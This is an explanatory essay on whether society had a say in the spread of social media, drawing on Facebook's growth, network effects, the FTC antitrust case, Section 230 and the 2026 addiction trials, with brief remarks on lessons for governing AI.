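# Did society have a say in the spread of social media, and what does the case suggest for governing AI?

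## What it would mean for society to have a say

Facebook began in 2004 as a website for students at Harvard University. In *One Billion People on Facebook*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (2012), announced that more than a billion people were using it every month. That was one in seven people on the planet, according to The Next Web's *Facebook officially passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2012). In the United States, no legislature voted on whether the service should spread, and Facebook did not need a regulator's license to open it to the public.

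Society may have had a say in the spread of social media, since a billion people signed up and many of them lived under elected governments that could have intervened. Whether either fact is enough depends on what having a say means. A reasonable definition is real influence over whether and how a technology spreads. The influence need not come from the state or come early, but it must be able to change the outcome, so a survey that nobody acts on does not count.

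### How the platforms grew

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reconstructed much of this history. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces competition law, tried to prove that Facebook's parent company held an illegal monopoly. The main steps in that history were as follows.

- 2004: Facebook launches at Harvard and then extends to other campuses.
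- September 2006: Facebook (2006) announces that anyone with a valid email address can join.
- 2011: 35% of Americans own a smartphone, a share that reaches 91% by 2024.
- April 2012: Facebook (2012) agrees to buy the photo-sharing app Instagram for about $1 billion.
- October 2012: Facebook passes a billion monthly users, 600 million of them on mobile devices.
- February 2014: Facebook (2014) agrees to buy the messaging app WhatsApp for $16 billion, plus $3 billion in stock for its founders and staff.
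- March 2016: Instagram's *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* (2016) announces a feed in order of predicted interest.
- 2018: The video app TikTok arrives in the United States, where it has more than 170 million monthly users by early 2025.
- 2020: Instagram adds Reels, short videos that an algorithm recommends, and Facebook follows in 2021.
- Late 2020: The FTC sues over the Instagram and WhatsApp purchases, both of which it had approved.
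- 2025: The FTC loses.
- October 2026: Meta, as the parent company has called itself since 2021, reports 3.64 billion daily users across its apps, according to Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*.

Social media changed considerably as it spread. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* distinguishes three ways for a post to reach people. Under a subscription model, it goes to the poster's followers. Under a network model, those followers can pass it on to their own followers, and so on. Under an algorithmic model, it goes to whoever the software predicts will respond to it, largely regardless of who follows whom. In the 2000s, neither Facebook nor Twitter let people reshare posts. Over two decades, the large platforms moved from the first model to the second and then towards the third, though nearly all mix the three.

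By January 2025, Americans spent 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at content from friends. Most of the rest went to videos from strangers. So a person who joined Facebook in 2008 chose something quite different from what the same account delivers now. When Instagram reordered its feed in 2016, it assured users that every post would still be there, "just in a different order". That was true of that first change. But the question of whether society has a say comes up at each redesign as well as at adoption, because a redesign affects people who have already joined.

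### Platforms, network effects and lock-in

A social media platform is an online service that carries mostly its users' own content, distributes it by algorithm, lets users interact and usually earns its money from advertising. Facebook and Instagram have never charged for their standard service, and Meta's advertising revenue rose from $80 million in 2009 to $161 billion in 2024. YouTube and TikTok fit this definition well, but WhatsApp fits it poorly because it mainly carries private messages. Both sides in the FTC case left WhatsApp out of the market they were arguing about.

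Platforms benefit from a network effect, which is the rise in a product's value to each user as more people use it. Telephones are the standard example, since a telephone is useless to its only owner. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, put a rough price on the effect in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. On average, students would pay $55 for four weeks of access to TikTok. When fewer other people on their campus used it, the figure fell to $39. That is a substantial drop, but more than two thirds of the value survived it, which makes sense for an app that mostly shows videos by strangers. One would expect a steeper fall for a service built on friends' posts. (The same researchers describe some platforms as product market traps, meaning that people use them while wishing they did not exist.)

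Lock-in is a state in which a product is so hard to leave that people stay even if they would prefer another. Network effects often produce lock-in, but not always. Email has a very strong network effect but fairly little lock-in to any one provider, because a person who switches can still write to everybody else. Most platforms do not allow this. The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier point out that people spend years building a following on one network and cannot take it with them. For the same reason, their *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (2025) proposes a legal right to move personal data between AI services.

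Lock-in can also weaken over time. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that many long-standing friend lists had become archives of people users once knew, which made friends' posts less interesting. This helped TikTok attract users. But a person who gives up Facebook for TikTok is still on social media, so evidence about switching between platforms is little help in judging whether people could have done without platforms altogether.

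### Why social media is a limited precedent

Some technologies matter because so much else depends on them. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995) gives the standard account of these general-purpose technologies, in which each has three properties. It is pervasive, meaning that many sectors of the economy use it as an input. It has inherent potential for technical improvement. It also has what the paper calls innovational complementarities: each improvement makes it more worthwhile for the sectors that use the technology to invent things of their own, and those inventions in turn raise the reward for improving the technology further. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, electricity, semiconductors, digital technology and the Internet among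 the examples.

Social media passes parts of this test. Billions of people use it, many businesses advertise on it, and occupations such as making videos for a living have grown up around it. But a steelworks or a hospital does not need Instagram the way it needs electricity. Social media's improvements also came largely from the technologies underneath it. When the court explained how Facebook and Instagram had changed, it pointed to the spread of smartphones, faster and cheaper mobile data, and advances in AI. It is therefore safer to treat social media as an application of general-purpose technologies than as a general-purpose technology itself.

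This difference in breadth limits what the case can teach about AI. A government can close or restrict a single app without shutting down the rest of the internet, but it could hardly do the same with electricity. In that respect, social media was easy to make decisions about. If societies still had no say in its spread, its breadth is a poor explanation. Evidence that they did have a say would not show that they can steer a much broader technology, which AI may turn out to be.

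### Collective choice and the sum of private choices

In a hypothetical town where most people travel by bus, one household buys a car because it is quicker and the bus will still be there when the car isn't available. The bus company loses a few fares. Then other households buy cars for the same reasons. As the company loses passengers, it cuts the evening service, which gives the remaining passengers a reason to buy cars too. After some years there are no buses, although each household chose only to buy a car and nobody voted to end the service.

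We can't tell from the car purchases whether the town would have voted for cars over buses. Suppose most households would rather have good buses and no car than a car and no buses. Each still has reason to buy a car, because one household's fares make almost no difference to whether the buses run. These households then end up with the outcome they like less, though they would have voted against it. If most households instead prefer cars whether or not the buses run, they make the same purchases, but a vote would have gone the same way as the market.

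In "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" (1966), the economist Alfred Kahn argued that private choices can add up to what people want, but are not guaranteed to. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reproduces a passage in which he imagines a hundred consumers whose separate choices together make one large market decision. He writes that it is "not necessarily true" that the same consumers would have voted for that decision if someone had put it to them.

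A collective choice is a decision that a group makes through a shared procedure, such as a vote, a law or a regulator's ruling. Its distinguishing feature is that someone poses the large question directly, such as whether to have buses at all. Making a choice collectively does not necessarily make it wiser, because voters may be ill-informed and regulators may defer to the industry they oversee.

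Companies do pay attention to the sum of private choices. Kahn acknowledged that a firm's large decision reflects its forecast of what a great many customers will do. When Facebook opened to the public in 2006, Zuckerberg said it was responding to requests from millions of people to join, and he may well have been right. But asking for an account doesn't show whether someone thinks everybody should have one.

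### Four routes to a say

A society can influence the spread of a technology by four routes, and it may succeed by one even if it fails by another. Each route needs its own test of influence, because some activity, such as a boycott or a parliamentary hearing, is easy to find on all of them.

The most immediate way for people to have a say is through individual use or refusal, which clearly works on a small scale. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains that almost every platform ranks posts mainly by how likely a particular user is to engage with them, so each click or pause affects what comes next. Meta even adjusts the number of ads to each person's reactions. Influencing the spread of the service is harder. For individual choice to have done that, people must have been able to stay away without losing more than they could reasonably bear, and their staying away must have been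 able to slow the platform's growth or alter its design. High user numbers do not show that the first condition held, because with a network effect, each person who joins makes it harder for others to refuse.

People can also seek a voice inside the company, though by default that voice belongs to the owners. When Facebook bought WhatsApp, the app's co-founder Jan Koum received a seat on Facebook's board, and WhatsApp's shareholders and employees were to receive 7.9% of Facebook's shares. WhatsApp's 450 million users received a promise that the service would keep running independently. Users do sometimes win concessions by complaining. An outcry over Instagram's turn towards recommended content forced the company to roll back some of the changes, as the Knight essay recounts. But the company kept the power to resume them, and between February 2023 and January 2025 the share of time that Americans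 on Instagram spent on friends' content fell by more than a third, while the share they spent on Reels more than tripled. A voice inside the company has worked if users or staff had a procedure that bound the management and that stopped or changed something the management wanted to do. Facebook's experiment with user votes is the obvious case to test against that standard.

A public decision during the spread is the route most like a vote on the buses. It has worked if a body answerable to the public considered the question while the outcome was still open, could realistically have refused or set conditions, and had its decision carried out. A considered decision to let the platforms grow would meet this test as well as a ban would. Inaction is harder to classify. A legislature that debates a bill and votes it down has made a decision, but one that never considers the matter has left the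 decision to others.

The FTC's review of the two purchases is the closest thing in the timeline to such a decision. Refusal was a real possibility. Facebook agreed to pay WhatsApp $1 billion in cash and another $1 billion in shares if the deal fell through for certain reasons, mainly a lack of regulatory approval. But the FTC was reviewing how a change of ownership would affect competition, and it did not have to decide whether a service of this kind should reach a billion people.

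That leaves correction by lawsuit, regulation or the break-up of a company once the technology is part of daily life. Such a correction has to change the product or its reach, so a fine that the company pays without doing anything differently would not be enough. Delay makes correction harder. The FTC brought its monopoly case in 2020, but the judge held that it had to prove a present or imminent violation, and by then the market had, in his account, changed markedly. A more recent attempt got further. In August 2026 Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. It agreed to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram and to put teenagers in age-appropriate accounts. Veiga reports that Meta still made a profit of $9.86 billion in the quarter when it took a $9.89 billion charge for the agreement. The promised account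 changes are therefore a better measure than the payment of whether this correction works, and they are only a few months old.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained that the big apps had grown alike because of new technological possibilities, users' responses and the companies' competitive choices. Much of the disagreement about social media is over which of these was decisive. One view is that commercial competition was decisive, because companies raced each other for users and advertising while the public choices that should have guided them became, in Sanders and Schneier's words, "policy debates we did not have". Another is that people decided, by using the platforms in enormous numbers and by electing the legislatures that set the rules. A third is that no society could really have refused, because the technology and the pressures behind it would have produced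 something like social media whatever anyone chose.

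## The view that commercial competition decided

People who hold that competition decided argue that competing companies made the decisions with the largest consequences, such as how a platform would earn money and what its software would show people, and that nobody else took up those decisions. They can hold this view and still accept that people opened accounts voluntarily.

### Sleepwalking into new ways of living

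The political theorist Langdon Winner gave this view its philosophical basis in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), long before the platforms existed. He argued that modern societies change the basic terms of human life while hardly noticing, which he called "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking. He traced this to people's habit of dividing technology into making, which they leave to engineers, and using, which seems as simple as picking up a tool for a purpose and putting it down. They therefore judge a new device on narrow grounds, such as whether it is convenient or works better than the old one.

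Judged that way, a purchase seems to concern only the buyer, as each car purchase did in the town that lost its buses. Winner, who also used cars as an example, pointed out that walking can arouse suspicion in cities such as Los Angeles, where roads and habits are built around driving. The U.S. Supreme Court once ruled on the case of a man whom San Diego police had repeatedly arrested because he liked to take long walks at night.

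Winner compared adopting a technology to entering a social contract whose terms come to light "only after the signing". One technology journalist has described almost exactly this experience with Facebook. In January 2009 the journalist told Slate readers that there was no longer any good reason to avoid the site, but later regretted the advice in a New York Times column, which Asharq Al-Awsat republished. Only a third of Americans went online by phone in 2009, and the journalist had not asked what would happen if everyone joined Facebook and then had it on their phones. This is one person's recollection, but the journalist had covered technology for nearly a decade. If someone with that experience did not ask, it is unlikely that many ordinary users did.

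Winner rejected technological determinism, the view that technology follows a course people can do little to alter, because it ignores the real choices that arise along the way. He thought people had the most freedom to choose when a technology first appeared, before equipment, investment and habit fixed the early decisions in place. He also thought a technology could do harm without anyone planning it. After researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester, the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. As far as Winner knew, nobody had argued that the researchers intended this.

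Ethics Unwrapped's *Technological Somnambulism*, a short explainer from the University of Texas, describes how Amish communities try out a new technology for a period and then ask whether it has brought people together or pulled them apart. After finding that a telephone in every home disrupted face-to-face contact, they installed one in the center of the community for emergencies. No American institution put Facebook through such a trial.

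### The debates that did not take place

Sanders and Schneier argue that the United States missed several decisions that were open almost twenty years ago, when social media was moving from a niche into the mainstream. They list who is responsible when technology lets people or companies get around existing law, how to protect personal data, whether to tax companies for the costs they impose on the public, and which products people choose to use.

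Privacy is Sanders and Schneier's best example. Europe adopted a comprehensive data protection law nearly ten years ago, and the United States still has none. They write that American companies now work hard to limit data collection and obtain consent, but only for their customers in the European Union. Since the same companies use much the same technology in both places, the difference must come largely from the law.

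They write that "we made the wrong decisions back then" and count politicians and citizens among those who made them, but they also write that the debates never happened. Both can be true if the decisions came early and nobody revisited them. For example, in 1996, eight years before Facebook existed, Congress passed Section 230, which shields online services from most liability for what users post.

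*The 6 Phases of the Death of the Open Internet* (Khoo, 2026) makes a stronger claim about today's concentrated, attention-driven internet: "This isn't what people wanted, nor was it inevitable." Khoo supports the second point fairly well. Thousands of internet providers competed for customers in the 1990s, and several social networks did in the 2000s. Companies and the government then made a series of decisions that could have gone differently. Facebook built a "walled garden" inside the open web, and in 2006 and 2007 it began to reward posts for the engagement they drew. In 2007 the US government let Google buy DoubleClick, then the largest advertising technology company. Congress passed no bills to rein in the technology companies between 2008 and 2012, by Khoo's count.

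Khoo offers much less evidence that people did not want the result. Most of his evidence is about harm rather than what people wanted, and he concedes that the public was attracted by "temporary benefits". Winner blamed a whole society for failing to pay attention, while Khoo blames a small group of self-interested people who forced bad policy on everyone else. If Winner is right, more public attention might have been enough to change the outcome, but on Khoo's account the public would also have had to defeat an organized opponent.

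### How a free service came to depend on time

Competition could settle so much without anyone intending the overall result partly because Facebook was free. Its users never received a bill that prompted them to ask whether the service was worth having.

The revenue of a platform funded by advertising is roughly the number of users multiplied by the hours each spends there, the number of ads per hour and the average price of an ad. A company that wants to grow can try to raise any of these, but showing more ads per hour tends to reduce the hours, because people dislike ads. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cited an experiment in which Facebook showed no ads to a small group of users, who then spent 7% more time on the platform. Zuckerberg described advertising to his board as a "tax". The effect is small, and Meta has shown ads freely. But more users and more hours increase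 revenue without this drawback, which makes them natural targets.

Documents from recent trials show that Meta did adopt them as targets. In February 2026 Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles in a lawsuit by a 20-year-old woman who alleged that Instagram and other platforms had hooked her as a child and damaged her mental health. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury an email in which Zuckerberg aimed to increase the time people spent by 12%. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) describes this as a goal for 2016 alone, whereas Good Morning America (2026) reported it as a three-year goal, which would be a little under 4% a year. Zuckerberg acknowledged that the company once had such goals and said, "we changed that".

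Lanier also presented later internal "milestones" projecting that daily use of Instagram would rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*. Zuckerberg disputed the lawyer's account of them. The milestones are weaker evidence than the email because a projection is not necessarily an instruction to staff. In March the jury found Meta and YouTube liable.

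Further documents came out in August 2026, when a group of states took Meta to trial in Oakland. The states' exhibits included a 2016 internal email that gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent" and a Meta study of how long children of roughly 10 to 12 kept using its product, according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. Meta's lawyers replied that research had found no clear link between teenagers' use of the apps and lower wellbeing. The judge never ruled on what the exhibits proved, because Meta's settlement with the states ended the trial on August 26 (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*).

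Former employees have given similar accounts. Kelly Stonelake, who worked with Meta for nearly 15 years, said that people inside the company often framed its growth goals as "maximizing engagement, opens per day, and time spent" (Bansal, 2026, *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles*). *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that Béjar, a former engineering director, testified in Oakland that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of measures to protect children. Neither is a neutral witness, because Stonelake is suing Meta and Béjar has now testified against it in three trials. But Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bansal that nobody was disputing that Meta sought engagement. The legal argument was over whether Meta had addicted and harmed users in a way that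 the law recognizes.

### Why the place of launch mattered

A company can set a target for growth and still fail to grow, because the network effect works against a new site. At first, few people have a reason to join. The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out how much can depend on this early stage.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied choices that depend on how many other people have already made them. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person will, because at that point the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. His main example is a riot, but he meant the model to apply equally to the spread of innovations.

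Suppose 100 people are in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the riot ends after the first person breaks the window, because nobody is willing to be the second rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51, but the first produces 100 rioters and the second produces one.

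Granovetter expressed this as an equation. Let r(t) be the number of people who have joined by round t, and let F(x) be the number whose threshold is x or lower. Then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops when F(r) equals r. In the original crowd, F(0) is 1, F(1) is 2, F(2) is 3, and the total keeps rising until it reaches 100. In the altered crowd, F(0) and F(1) are both 1, so the total stays at 1. But F(2) is still 3, so if anyone could persuade one more person to join at the start, all the others would follow.

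The people who count towards someone's threshold for joining a social network are mostly people they know. Suppose a new site has 100 enthusiastic members. On a campus of 2,000 students, they are 5% of the students, and many of the others will know at least one of them. If the same 100 people are scattered across a country of 300 million, almost nobody will have a friend on the site. A student who would join once 5% of her acquaintances had done so may well join in the first case and never consider it in the second.

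This is why Facebook's expansion from Harvard to one campus after another mattered. Each campus was a small, dense group in which a few early members could get the rest to join. Zuckerberg and his colleagues chose where to start, in what order to expand, and when to open the site to everyone. Winner thought the freedom to make such choices was greatest when a technology was first introduced, and they made theirs while the site was too small for any legislature to take an interest.

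Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a crowd does. Facebook's billion members therefore do not prove that people had an unusually strong desire for it, and users of an earlier network that collapsed may have liked that network just as much.

But the model does not show that social networks needed the Harvard launch to spread. MySpace, Friendster and dozens of smaller competitors were looking for their own initial groups of users in the same years, and with so many attempts, one was likely to succeed. The choice of where to launch therefore better explains why Facebook and its rules prevailed than why people ended up on a social network at all.

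### Rivals, defaults and the features that stayed

The main danger to a large network is that another network will pass its own threshold. In February 2012, two months before Facebook agreed to buy Instagram, Zuckerberg wrote in an internal email that "what we're really buying is time", as Silberling (2025) reported in *Meta wins antitrust trial as judge denies that it’s a monopoly*. He later testified that he had written such emails early in the process and that they did not capture the full extent of his interest in Instagram, according to NewsNation's *Meta prevails in historic FTC antitrust case*. The email is good evidence that holding off a competitor was one motive. No one knows what Instagram would have become as an independent company, and the court did not need to consider that question to decide the FTC's case.

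Competition continued after the purchases. Meta copied TikTok's format in Reels to keep people on its own apps. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that his team built Reels into every tab of the app. That made Reels a default, something users get unless they take steps to avoid it. TikTok later told Australian regulators that its videos, Reels and YouTube's version were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable".

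The Reels episode may be the best evidence that competition, rather than any particular executive, decided the outcome. Even if Mosseri had preferred to keep Instagram for friends' photographs, he would still have been losing users' time to TikTok. Facebook's purchase of Instagram is evidence against this, because Facebook was trying to escape competition and was rich enough to do so. "Commercial competition" therefore covers both the pressure on companies and the power that the winners gained from it.

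The evidence is weaker for the last step in the argument, that companies kept features because usage rose, even when there were reasons to drop them. Bloomberg Government's *Instagram Boss Grilled in Trial on Teen Use* (2026) reports that Mosseri was questioned in Los Angeles about keeping features that researchers had flagged as harmful to teenagers, and about his handling of a controversy over image filters that alter a person's appearance. This does not show that he kept them for the sake of usage. Béjar's testimony is more relevant. He told the Oakland court that many products were released with safety "not a consideration" at first, and gave Reels as an example. Facebook had also kept its News Feed in 2006 despite a large protest by users.

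### What demand explains and what it leaves over

None of this would have worked if people had not wanted to be in touch with each other. The columnist who came to regret promoting Facebook was an immigrant who had felt cut off from relatives in South Africa. When many of them joined in 2007 and 2008, the columnist felt connected to them in a way that had never seemed possible before. Zuckerberg made a similar point more generally in Los Angeles, saying that people want to use Instagram more because it is valuable.

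Users also helped cause changes that critics tend to blame on the companies. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that people had become less willing to post publicly and had moved to private messages and group chats. In one internal document, Instagram staff warned that they were running out of posts from friends and family to show. Videos from strangers partly replaced the posts that users were no longer sharing publicly.

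Some people who argue that competition decided the outcome therefore overstate their case. Competition set the terms on which people could satisfy their wish to communicate, but it did not create that wish. Those terms included who owned the network, what the software ranked highly and how the company made its money.

The evidence about internal targets holds up well against this reply. A wish to keep up with relatives abroad explains why someone opens Facebook, but not why the company would want that person to spend 12% longer there. More time can be a sign that a service has improved, as Zuckerberg argued, but a company that earns money from each extra hour has reason to pursue the hours whether or not the service has improved.

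The complaint about advertising is weaker. European regulators require Meta to offer versions without ads, at €5.99 a month on the web and €7.99 in the apps, and fewer than 0.01% of users have taken them. Apparently almost nobody minds the ads enough to pay that much to remove them. But the offer came after people had spent many years paying nothing, so it is weak evidence of what they would have chosen at the outset.

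Personal data is a harder case for the argument from demand, because people can accept terms only if they know them. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had willfully lied on 26 occasions, including about data privacy, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. To the extent that users relied on such statements, their continued use is poor evidence that they agreed to what the company was doing.

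Sanders and Schneier are right that most of the debates that mattered never took place, but Congress did act to some extent. Khoo himself mentions two laws of 1998, one on copyright and one on children's privacy online, and adds that neither required transparency from platforms or safety measures for the general population. Europe's ad-free versions suggest that a public authority could go much further, since regulators required Meta to offer them whatever its competitors were doing. Competition set the terms of use only where governments had left them open, as the United States mostly had.

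## The view that people chose, through their own use and their laws

A government can also choose not to regulate. People who think society did have a say in the spread of social media argue that Americans joined some platforms and abandoned others, and that they elected a Congress that put in writing its reasons for keeping regulators away from the internet.

### Platforms that users abandoned or ignored

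Nobody had to open a Facebook account, and MySpace's decline suggests that people could also leave a network they had joined. In August 2005 MySpace had 21.8 million monthly visitors in the United States to Facebook's 8.3 million, according to The Independent's *News Corp. sells ailing Myspace for $35 million*. News Corp. bought MySpace that year for $580 million, and a year later Google agreed to pay $900 million to run the site's search function and sell the accompanying ads. MySpace's American audience peaked at 76.3 million in October 2008 and fell to about 35 million by May 2011. News Corp. then sold the site for $35 million.

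MySpace had money, bands and its users' friends, yet it lost more than half its American audience in under three years. If network effects simply trapped people, that should not have happened. The Los Angeles Times' *News Corp. sells Myspace for $35 million* puts much of the blame on management, since executives came and went and the site was slow to add new features. That explanation supports the view that people chose, because it means users noticed a worse product and left.

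Google had even more reach than News Corp. It tied its own network, Google+, to Gmail, Blogger and YouTube, according to Gizmodo's *Google's Failed Social Network Google+ Will Be No More*. Google admitted in *Project Strobe*, its 2018 notice closing the consumer version, that 90% of visits to Google+ lasted less than five seconds.

The failure of Google+ is weaker evidence of public choice than it seems. People lose nothing by ignoring a new network while their friends are on another one, so the network effect that made Facebook hard to leave also made Google+ easy to refuse. MySpace is better evidence, because its users gave up an established network.

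Facebook's users have also shifted their time fairly readily. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that young adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter as TikTok surged. It also relied on an experiment by John List, an expert witness for Meta, who recruited 6,000 people and offered some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Those offered the money cut their time by about two thirds. People who were helplessly attached to an app would presumably have asked for more than $4 an hour.

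However, users who punish a company tend to do it by moving to another one. When List paid people to use Facebook less, most of the apps that gained disproportionately from the freed time were other platforms, especially Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. Similarly, within nine months of India's 2020 ban on TikTok, Indians were spending about 150% more time on Instagram, compared with a rise of about 25% in a weighted average of other countries that List had built for comparison.

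Defenders of the view can fairly reply that we should expect this behavior if people like social media and are choosy about the brand. But we should expect the same behavior from people who would rather be rid of social media but can only leave one at a time, like the households in the town that lost its buses. If the parents of a school class arrange everything on Facebook, a parent who quits alone misses the arrangements, though nobody would miss anything if they all switched to an email list. MySpace's users could get around this problem because Facebook was there for them all to move to.

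### Why Congress passed Section 230

The claim about legislatures rests mainly on Section 230, which Congress wrote with a particular problem in mind. At the time, an online service could reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all. Under defamation law, a newspaper is liable for whatever it prints, whereas a newsstand is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what it was selling. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, which did not edit its forums, as a newsstand. In 1995 a New York court rejected the argument that Prodigy, another early online service, was also more like a newsstand. It ruled that Prodigy was the publisher of an allegedly libelous message on one of its boards, because the company used screening software and volunteer-style "Board Leaders" to remove offensive posts.

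Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden drafted an amendment to remove this incentive, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) recounts. Cox had a second aim. He told the House that he did not want "a Federal Computer Commission with an army of bureaucrats regulating the Internet".

The amendment became law in February 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. It gives online services two protections:

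- Courts may not treat a service, or a user of one, as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.
- A service is not liable for removing, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable.

Whoever wrote the libel remains liable for it. The protections also do not apply to federal criminal law or intellectual property law, among other exceptions. The U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* declares it U.S. policy to preserve a competitive free market for the internet, "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

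In Section 230, Congress clearly chose a hands-off approach to the internet. Other parts of the same act took the opposite approach and imposed liability directly for sending obscene or harassing material online. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down two of these direct restrictions as unconstitutional, while Section 230 survived. The hands-off regime under which Facebook grew up was therefore partly the result of Congress's choice and partly the result of the Court's ruling.

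### How courts extended the law

Judges also decided how far the protection reached. Soon after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an ad on America Online for T-shirts that celebrated the attack and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran received threats and asked the company to take the ad down. The company removed it, but a similar one appeared. He sued, arguing that a company that knows about a harmful post should be at least as liable as a newsstand.

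In 1997 a federal appeals court rejected the argument that a complaint was enough to make a service liable for what a user had posted. It reasoned that services would protect themselves from such liability by restricting what people could post. The free-speech group FIRE still quotes the court's warning about an "obvious chilling effect" when it defends Section 230. Most other appeals courts adopted the reasoning and applied it well beyond libel. In 2008 one of them rejected a suit by a girl who had met her attacker through MySpace and blamed the site's lack of basic safety measures. The judges held that she was really suing over the publication of messages between users.

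The objection about timing is strongest here, because Congress could not have weighed the effects of platforms that did not yet exist. A federal judge wrote in 2019 that Section 230's immunity now covered activities "undreamt of in 1996". Rozenshtein (2023), in *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230*, adds that many of the dominant readings differ substantially from what Congress originally intended. Part of the problem is visible in the statute's finding that online services offered users "a great degree of control over the information that they receive". That was a reasonable description of people choosing which message board to read, but it doesn't fit a feed in which software picks most of the videos well.

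Defenders reasonably answer that Congress had many chances to change its mind. In 2018, when Facebook was already enormous, Congress amended Section 230 to allow certain claims over sex trafficking but left the core protections in place. Members have introduced many other bills to narrow or repeal the law, but *Liability for Algorithmic Recommendations* (Holmes, 2023) describes the text as mostly unchanged since 1996. The 2018 vote is better evidence of a choice than the original one because members knew by then what a large platform was. But that vote was about sex trafficking, and members did not have to decide whether the same protection should cover a feed that recommends strangers' videos to children.

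Courts have begun to narrow Section 230 without waiting for Congress. In 2021 a federal appeals court let a case proceed against Snapchat over a filter that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the state's claims that Meta had designed its platform to be addictive to proceed, according to EPIC's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Recognizes Section 230 Is No Bar* (2026). The Los Angeles jury that found against Meta and YouTube in March awarded $6 million, and roughly 1,600 cases were then pending, according to Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. Courts have thus applied the same words to block one claim about design and allow another, which makes it hard to credit the whole outcome to an elected legislature.

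### Features that users invented

Users also shaped the products they chose. When Twitter launched in March 2006, it had no replies, reposts or hashtags. Users invented them by typing symbols into ordinary messages, and the company later built each one into the service, according to an account carried by Canal Meio. Users began addressing each other with the @ sign in November 2006.

Chris Messina, a Twitter user who worked in the technology industry, proposed marking subjects with the # sign, which an older chat system had used to label its rooms. Messina recalled to Smithsonian Magazine that Twitter's co-founder Biz Stone told him it was ugly. The Conversation's *Twitter and the way of the hashtag* reports Stone's verdict as "Hashtags are for nerds". Messina still lobbied prominent users and media organizations to tag their reports during the San Diego fires of 2007, and the practice spread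 until the company accepted it.

In this case, users did get something that the management did not want. But Messina was an industry insider who could make his pitch in Twitter's offices, and no procedure required the founders to listen to him.

The retweet probably mattered more. By copying one another's messages, people began to move Twitter from the subscription model to the network model before the company did, so critics of viral posts cannot attribute that change entirely to corporate design, at least at Twitter. In *The Hardest Part Is Always People*, the sociologist González-Bailón (2026) writes that people who have little choice about adopting a technology still choose what to use it for. She also compares resisting a network effect to resisting a powerful wave. People can influence how a platform is used more easily than whether it becomes dominant.

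### The liberal objection to a public veto

If an American agency could have refused Facebook a license in 2006, its officials would have decided whether millions of people could use a new way to talk to each other, including about those officials. Many liberals think no agency should have this power. They can accept that society never voted on social media and be glad it didn't, much as most people are glad that nobody votes on whether a newspaper may open.

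Several writers apply this reasoning to current restrictions. Molly Buckley, in a June 2026 essay on Techdirt's *moral panic* page, attacks bills in several US states that would keep young people off social media. Her most practical argument is that the bills would also affect adults, because a platform can't exclude children without working out everyone's age. It must either collect identity documents and biometric data or guess from people's behavior. Both methods will wrongly shut out some adults and increase surveillance. This argument holds even if social media is bad for teenagers. *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas* (Calvert, 2026) similarly welcomes a July ruling that blocked a Texas law requiring platforms to monitor and filter content.

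Lawsuits raise the same worry. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that Meta could not immediately appeal a decision denying it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services of every size will now have to fight long cases before getting them dismissed. Mike Masnick argues on Techdirt's *section 230* page that early dismissal was the law's main benefit. Meta can afford a trial, but the owner of a small forum may delete a lawful post to avoid one.

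Law professor Eric Goldman, quoted in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), calls the line between designing a platform and publishing other people's posts "illusory", because a feed consists of those posts and its design is a way of presenting them. He is right about ranking, which is hard to regulate without affecting what people see, but seems wrong about some other features. For example, a rule against sending children notifications at night would apply to every post, whatever it said.

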